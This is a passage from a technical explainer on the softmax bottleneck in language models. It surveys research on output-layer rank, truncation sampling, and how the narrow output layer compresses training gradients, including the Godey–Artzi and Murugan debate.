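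Real distributions are seldom uniform. Basri and Jacobs derive bounds showing that even random token vectors can give the top m tokens accurate probabilities for "rather large values" of m. Experiments with random and trained output layers support these bounds. Basri and Jacobs also derive upper limits on how many probabilities any trained output layer can specify, and question whether the bottleneck significantly limits large language models.

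Counting equations and unknowns makes the positive result plausible. Setting the logits of m tokens means solving m linear equations in the d entries of the hidden state. If the m token vectors are linearly independent, which requires m to be at most d, a solution exists for any choice of logits. The logits of the other tokens must also stay well below those of the chosen ones. This is easier if the token vectors behave like random vectors, which are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions. In 2,560 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random vectors is typically about 0.02. A hidden state built from a modest number of such token vectors therefore has small dot products with most of the others.

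These results show only that solutions exist, and training might not find them. The LessWrong post *neural networks learn bloom filters* gives a little evidence that it can. Its author trained a tiny network to spread probability evenly over a given set of tokens, from a vocabulary much larger than the network's width. The network learned to assign each token a seemingly random subset of its internal dimensions. It then marked every dimension assigned to any token in the given set, and a token scored highest when all its dimensions were marked. Occasionally the tokens in the set covered all the dimensions of another token, which then also received a share of the probability. Otherwise the network put nearly all the probability on the right tokens. The input specified which tokens to choose, so the experiment tests the output geometry and not language prediction, and the author has no evidence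 that large models work this way.

### When an unlikely token lies between two likely ones

A trained model may lack a good arrangement of token vectors even if one exists. In *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions* (2022), Chang and McCallum point out that a single hidden state cannot be close to all the likely next words if the vectors of other words lie between them. They argue that this holds regardless of model or training data size.

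Suppose the vector for "Wednesday" lies exactly halfway between those for "Monday" and "Friday". Its probability is then always the square root of the product of theirs, as with the middle token in the earlier one-dimensional example. In a text about a class that meets only on Mondays and Fridays, suppose each of these days has probability 1/2. The best the model can do is give all three days 1/3, even though Wednesday should have probability 0. This serious error raises its average loss from 0.69 to 1.10.

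A mixture of two softmaxes solves this problem, because one can predict "Monday" and the other "Friday", while both give "Wednesday" almost nothing.

The example depends on the vector for "Wednesday" lying exactly on the line. If it lies slightly to one side, the hidden state can lower the score of "Wednesday" by pointing away from that side, although this also changes the score of every other token whose vector has a component in that direction. A wider layer has more directions for separating words. The general theorems do not determine how often such collisions harm predictions, because that depends on the vectors that training produces.

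### Errors among unlikely tokens

Even when a model gets the likely tokens right, it may give too much probability to tokens that should have almost none. This matters when a program generates text by sampling from the model's distribution. If nonsensical tokens have 0.1% of the probability at each step, a text of 1,000 tokens has a 63% chance of containing at least one. Programs therefore often use truncation sampling, which discards tokens below some probability threshold before drawing one.

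In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) suggest that truncation works well partly because it removes errors caused by the softmax bottleneck. They prove that if a model never underestimates the logarithm of a token's probability by more than δ, it never overestimates any token's probability by more than 1 − exp(−δ). Every token keeps at least a fraction exp(−δ) of its true probability, so at most 1 − exp(−δ) can be misplaced. A truncation threshold at or above that level therefore removes every token whose true probability is zero.

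The guarantee is more useful when δ is small. If δ is 0.01, a threshold of about 0.01 is enough. But the paper's general upper bound on δ is the size of the model's most negative log-probability, which is at least 12.4 for a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens. A δ of 12.4 would require a threshold of 0.999996, which would discard almost every token. The theorem explains how truncation could work, but it doesn't show that the thresholds in common use are high enough or that the bottleneck causes most of the errors.

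Finlayson and colleagues also propose a sampling method aimed at the bottleneck itself. If training has found the best hidden state for a context, the average token vector is the same under the model's distribution as under the true one. So if every distribution with this average gives a token some probability, that token's true probability must be above zero. The method keeps the tokens that pass this test, so it can keep an unlikely token and reject a likelier one, which no probability threshold can do. In pilot studies with settings close to greedy decoding, it beat threshold methods in automatic and human evaluations.

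A narrow layer can do so much without contradicting the rank theorem because the theorem is about exact log-probabilities for every token, and a tiny error in a probability can be a huge error in its logarithm. If a token's true probability is one in a trillion and the model gives it one in a million, the probability is off by less than a millionth, but the logarithm is off by 13.8. Giving a token a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.5 changes the logarithm by only 0.22. The constructions for one token or for k tokens get the likely tokens right, but the geometry determines how the remaining probability is divided among the others. In the six-token example, tokens 3 and 4 are about 26 billion times as likely as tokens 1 and 6 only because of their positions on the curve.

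### Predicting a string in several steps

The rank limit applies to a single prediction, but a model generates a text through many predictions. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. A width of V − 1 can match any distribution over V tokens, so a small enough vocabulary removes the bottleneck at every step. A model that predicts single bytes needs 256 symbols and perhaps one more to mark the end of the text, so a width of 256 is enough.

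A model that spells out the days of the week one letter at a time avoids the problem. It gives "M" and "F" probability of about 1/2 each as the first letter and "W" almost none, then completes the word it has begun. Each prefix is a new context with its own hidden state, so the model can treat the three words independently, which it could not do in one step. If the network can produce any hidden state that a context requires, as the converse of the rank theorem also assumes, a character-level model can express any distribution over strings of limited length that gives every string some probability.

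The same is true, in the limit, of a model with a large vocabulary that includes the single bytes, because it could ignore its longer tokens and spell everything out. Width 257 would be enough, with 256 dimensions to set the proportions among the bytes and the end marker, and one to lower the probability of every other token. But ordinary training does not encourage this. A fixed program splits the training text into tokens, and the loss is lowest when the model predicts those tokens, so the model still has to choose among the whole vocabulary at each step. Spelling would also require several predictions for each word, and the network would have to work out the right distribution after every letter.

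## Does the narrow output layer hold back language models in practice?

Output layers a few hundred dimensions wide make predictions measurably worse. Large models use output layers several thousand dimensions wide, where the effects found so far are small and researchers disagree about what causes them.

### Fitting real text with a limited rank

The high-rank hypothesis is about true probabilities, which are unknown, but the frequencies in a training corpus can stand in for them. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, by Zachary Izzo, uses the training text of Pythia, a family of open research models with up to 12 billion parameters. Izzo sampled 83,963 rare and common strings of 1 to 64 tokens and counted the tokens that followed each string throughout the corpus.

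Izzo then fitted a logit matrix to these frequencies, using a rank of 2,560, the width of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The fitting procedure directly adjusted a separate hidden state for each string and a separate vector for each token, so the rank was the only constraint.

Izzo measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common. The free matrix came far closer to the corpus frequencies than any Pythia model, including the largest, which has a width of 5,120. Izzo concludes that the high-rank hypothesis fails, at least on this sample, and that transformers do not fully use the rank they have.

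Izzo's main caveat is the sample size. Pythia made about 300 billion predictions during training, and nobody knows whether rank 2,560 would still be enough for many more contexts than Izzo sampled. Izzo argues that the gap is smaller than it looks because the sampled strings occur about 254 billion times in total. But repeated strings don't make the fit harder, because the rank depends only on the number of different contexts.

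The sample also contains many easy cases. The median entropy of its distributions is 0.24 nats, the same as a choice between two tokens with probabilities of about 0.935 and 0.065. Two dimensions are enough to represent one likely token, and 2k dimensions are enough for an even split among k tokens, so 2,560 dimensions are more than enough for these cases.

Some of Pythia's apparent error is noise in the counts. In the tenth of the sample where the 12-billion-parameter model differed most from the frequencies, the median string occurred only twice in the corpus. The free matrix can fit this noise, but a good language model shouldn't. Noise cannot explain the errors on common strings, though. Among strings with at least 10,000 occurrences, the model's error rose with the entropy of the true continuations (a Spearman correlation of 0.81, where 1 means the two orderings agree perfectly). Large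 models have trouble with ambiguous contexts, but the free matrix's fit suggests rank is not the main reason.

A close fit in probability does not show that the exact log-probability matrix has low rank, because errors on unlikely tokens barely affect total variation distance. Izzo's result therefore does not rule out the hypothesis that the matrix has high rank, but it is evidence against the hypothesis's practical importance.

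### Small models that get worse late in training

The earlier paper *Why do small language models underperform?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) attributes a late-training rise in loss in the smallest Pythia models, those with up to 410 million parameters, to the bottleneck. The 160-million-parameter model, which has a width of 768, got worse between its best saved version and its last. Its accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, fell from 79.6% to 73.4%, and its perplexity on WikiText rose from 30.5 to 33.4.

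At about the same time, the final hidden states of models with 160 million parameters or fewer began to point in nearly the same direction for every context. The singular values of their output layers had been growing more equal, but then one abruptly became much larger than the rest. Godey and colleagues attribute the decline to the difficulty of mapping a narrow hidden state to high-rank distributions. But the evidence is that the decline and these changes coincided in one family of models. They note that OPT-125m, a model of similar size, shows no strong sign of the same degeneration.

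In their other, more direct experiment, they froze several trained networks, gave each a new output layer of limited rank, and trained only that layer on about 150 million tokens. Predictions became noticeably worse once the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of network size. This threshold may be too high for a model trained normally, with a narrow layer from the start, because such a model can adapt its hidden states to that layer. The frozen networks had learned hidden states that suited a full output layer.

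Godey and colleagues built tables of next-token probabilities from counts of five-token sequences. Approximations of these tables needed 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions to halve the error and 10,000 to 15,000 to make it negligible. These figures overstate the width a model needs, because they are for approximating probabilities, not logits. For example, if each context were always followed by its own unique token, the probability table would have full rank, but an output layer of width 2 could approximate it as closely as desired.

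### Low rank across longer continuations

In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2026) took up to 10,000 opening passages and as many continuations, joined every passage to every continuation, and recorded a model's logits for the token that would follow each combination. Each row of the resulting table holds one passage's logits for all the continuations.

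The output layer limits the rank of the columns for any one continuation to the width d. The whole table can have a higher rank, because a passage leads to a different hidden state after each continuation. With F continuations, the rank could reach F × d, or the number of passages if that is smaller. Yet low-rank matrices approximated the tables of trained models well. This structure was absent from the table of an untrained model and appeared early in training, so it comes from what the models learn rather than from the shape of the output layer.

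"Low" here means low compared with the size of the table. For OLMo-7B, the i-th singular value was roughly proportional to 1/i^0.536. When the exponent is above 0.5, the squares of the singular values have a finite sum, so for any chosen relative accuracy, some fixed rank is enough however large the table grows. But 0.536 is only slightly above 0.5, so if the pattern continued indefinitely, accounting for 90% of that sum would take a rank in the tens of trillions.

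The structure is still strong enough to use for generating text. Golowich and colleagues expressed the row for a target passage as a weighted sum of the rows for scrambled, meaningless passages. They then applied the same weights to the model's logits after those passages and generated 15 tokens that continued the target. When they fitted the weights using only the logits immediately after each passage, the total mismatch with the model's real predictions almost tripled, so the table of single next tokens lacks much of the information in the longer table.

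These results provide little evidence about whether output layers are wide enough. The tables contain predictions only from models with a narrow output layer, so they cannot show what a model with a wider one would have learned. Golowich and colleagues point out that the single-token limit does affect security, because an outsider who collects enough next-token logits from a closed model can infer the model's width from their rank.

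### How the output layer compresses the training signal

Godey and Artzi argue that the main harm lies in training and not in what the layer can express. Each prediction produces a logit gradient g with V entries, one per token. Backpropagation, the procedure that carries gradients from the output back through the network, multiplies each token's vector by its entry and adds up the results:

gradient for h = Σᵢ gᵢwᵢ

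The sum has only d numbers, and the rest of the network learns from these alone.

The earlier model of width 1, with token vectors 1, 0 and −1, shows what gets lost. At a hidden state of ln 4, the three tokens have probabilities of 0.76, 0.19 and 0.05. If token 2 comes next, the logit gradient is (0.76, −0.81, 0.05), so a step against it would raise token 2's logit and lower mainly token 1's. The gradient for the hidden state is 0.76 − 0.05 = 0.71. A step against this gradient reduces the hidden state, which lowers token 1's logit and raises token 3's by the same amount, but leaves token 2's at zero.

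The network receives only the projection of the logit gradient onto the space of logit changes that changing the hidden state can produce. In the example, the projection is (0.36, 0, −0.36) and the discarded part is (0.40, −0.81, 0.40).

Godey and Artzi measured the discarded part of the gradient in five model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen3, and found that it had 95% to 99% of the full gradient's length. The surviving part has 14% to 31% of the full length, not 1% to 5%, because the two parts are perpendicular and their lengths combine by Pythagoras' theorem.

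A random set of d directions would keep about d/V of the gradient's squared length, or about a tenth of its length for Qwen3.5-4B. Godey and Artzi report in their later work on copying that trained output layers do about as well as random ones. But for a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, fewer than 1,000 well-chosen directions could capture 70% of the gradient.

Nonlinear output layers still compress the gradient. Whatever function turns d numbers into V logits, small changes to those d numbers can move the logits in at most d independent directions, and the gradient passed back to them has d entries. In a mixture of softmaxes, the gradient still passes back through the network's single final vector.

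### Is the discarded part any use?

Backpropagation still gives the exact gradient for the hidden state, even though most of the gradient's length is lost. With the token vectors fixed, no other small step of the same length in the hidden state lowers the loss more. The discarded part describes logit changes that no hidden state could produce. In the example, it would raise the logit of token 2 and lower the other two equally, which is impossible because the logit of token 2 is always zero.

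The discarded part still trains the output layer, because the gradient for each token vector, gᵢh, uses the token's full entry gᵢ in the logit gradient. In the example, a gradient descent step moves token 2's vector up from zero, and the hidden state can then influence that token's logit.

Godey and Artzi also prove a theorem that covers the whole update, including changes to the output layer. To first order, one training step changes the logit matrix by a matrix of rank at most 2d, with up to d from the new hidden states and up to d from the new token vectors. The ideal change can have a rank close to V, in which case no step can match it exactly. But this largely restates the original rank limit, since a matrix whose rank cannot exceed d after any step cannot change freely in V dimensions.

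In a comparison on batches of 1,024 tokens, changing the logits directly along their gradient lowered the loss far more than an equally large change made through the hidden states. But the direct change adjusts each position's logits separately, which no model with shared token vectors could do, and it would not improve the model's predictions on other text.

A poor set of directions could slow learning over many steps, but only training runs, not the geometry alone, can show whether it does.

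### Training with a restricted output layer

Godey and Artzi trained eight models with about 2 billion parameters each on 11 billion tokens. The models had a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, and differed only in the rank of the output layer. The full-rank model reached the rank-32 model's final loss after 700 million tokens, about one-sixteenth of the training tokens.

| Output rank | Average score on six benchmarks | LAMBADA perplexity |
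|---|---|---|
| 32 | 42.0% | 406.6 |
| 64 | 45.2% | 129.7 |
| 128 | 46.3% | 73.2 |
| 256 | 49.1% | 47.9 |
| 512 | 49.2% | 43.3 |
| 1,024 | 50.4% | 38.1 |
| 2,048 | 50.5% | 37.6 |
| 4,096 | 50.8% | 37.3 |

Most of the improvement comes at ranks far below the width of any current large model, and the factor of 16 applies only to the extreme case. Raising the rank from 1,024 to 4,096 increased the average score by 0.4 points and lowered LAMBADA perplexity by 2%. The loss curves were still separate at the top of the range, so extra rank was still helping.

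The Hugging Face page for the released models, *Gradient Bottleneck*, attributes any gap between them to the compressed gradient alone. The experiment can't support this, because a low-rank output layer also restricts the distributions the model can express. The frozen networks of 2024 also got worse below rank 1,000, even though no gradient reached them.

In *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, Murugan (2026) replied to Godey and Artzi with an experiment that separates the output layer's effect on the gradient from its limit on what the model can express. Murugan left the output layer and its updates unchanged and lowered only the rank of the gradient sent back into the rest of the network. In a model of width 96 with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, halving the rank of this gradient raised the loss by 0.059, while halving the rank of the output layer raised it by 0.180.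 In a smaller model of width 32 that predicts bytes, lowering only the gradient's rank to 16 raised the loss by 44% as much as lowering the output layer's rank to 16. At rank 4, it raised the loss by 69% as much.

A weaker training signal can therefore do damage without any loss of expressivity, but in most of these comparisons it accounted for less than half of the total damage. This split is rough because Murugan's restricted networks followed a gradient that was wrong for their own predictions, whereas a model with a truly narrow layer gets the exact one. The models were also about a thousand times smaller than Godey and Artzi's. The experiment removed directions that normally reach the network, so it doesn't show that the directions an ordinary model discards would help.

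Murugan also confirmed that the discarded part matters to the output layer, since removing it from that layer's updates raised the byte model's loss by 0.63. In another test, adding thousands of output tokens that were never correct, up to 4,096 in total, left the loss almost unchanged. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model quickly learns to give these tokens almost no probability, after which they contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

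### The repeated-symbol language

Only one of Godey and Artzi's original training experiments rules out limited expressivity as an explanation. They invented a language, SpamLang, in which every text is a single random symbol repeated. An output layer of width 2 can express this language to any precision, and their model had a width of 576. They trained it on 41 million tokens with vocabularies from 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. The model learned the language easily when the vocabulary was small, but at 131,072 symbols no learning rate they tried worked properly, and the generated texts were mostly wrong symbols.

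Godey and Artzi point out that even in the largest vocabulary each symbol occurred about 300 times. Murugan objects that these occurrences are not independent. Each training text was 64 tokens long, so a symbol appeared in only about five texts, compared with about 600 texts for the smallest vocabulary. Enlarging the vocabulary in this experiment therefore also reduced the amount of useful data.

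To test the objection, Murugan trained a very simple model to map each symbol to a fixed partner. Accuracy was 100% with 128 one-token texts per symbol but 27% with two 64-token texts per symbol, although both give the same number of training positions. But Murugan paired the symbols at random, which removed the general rule, "repeat the last symbol", that a transformer could apply to rare symbols too. The result makes scarce data a plausible but unproven cause of the SpamLang failure. Training on many more texts at the largest vocabulary would help show whether it was the cause.

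In October 2026, Godey and Artzi repeated the experiment with up to 512,000 symbols. An ordinary model reached 34% accuracy at the largest size, while a model with the copying output they added solved the task at every size. They attribute the difference to the second route that copying gives the gradient. However, a model that can point to the previous symbol doesn't need to learn anything specific to that symbol, so it should succeed whichever explanation is right.

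Their gradient-blocking test on real text has a similar weakness, because the block also stopped the network from learning hidden states that make copying work well. But copying also improved predictions of tokens the model did not copy, which is harder to explain without some general benefit to training.

Attempts to repair the signal directly have failed so far. Godey and Artzi tried pushing the token vectors towards right angles, penalizing badly aligned updates, and sending the error back through fixed random weights, but each slowed training. Murugan tried several extra routes for the discarded part of the signal, and none reliably beat well-tuned backpropagation. He argues that a convincing demonstration would need a method that adds a route for the missing signal, leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and trains better than backpropagation across many model sizes. The copying output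 does not meet that standard, because it changes the predictions as well as the gradient.
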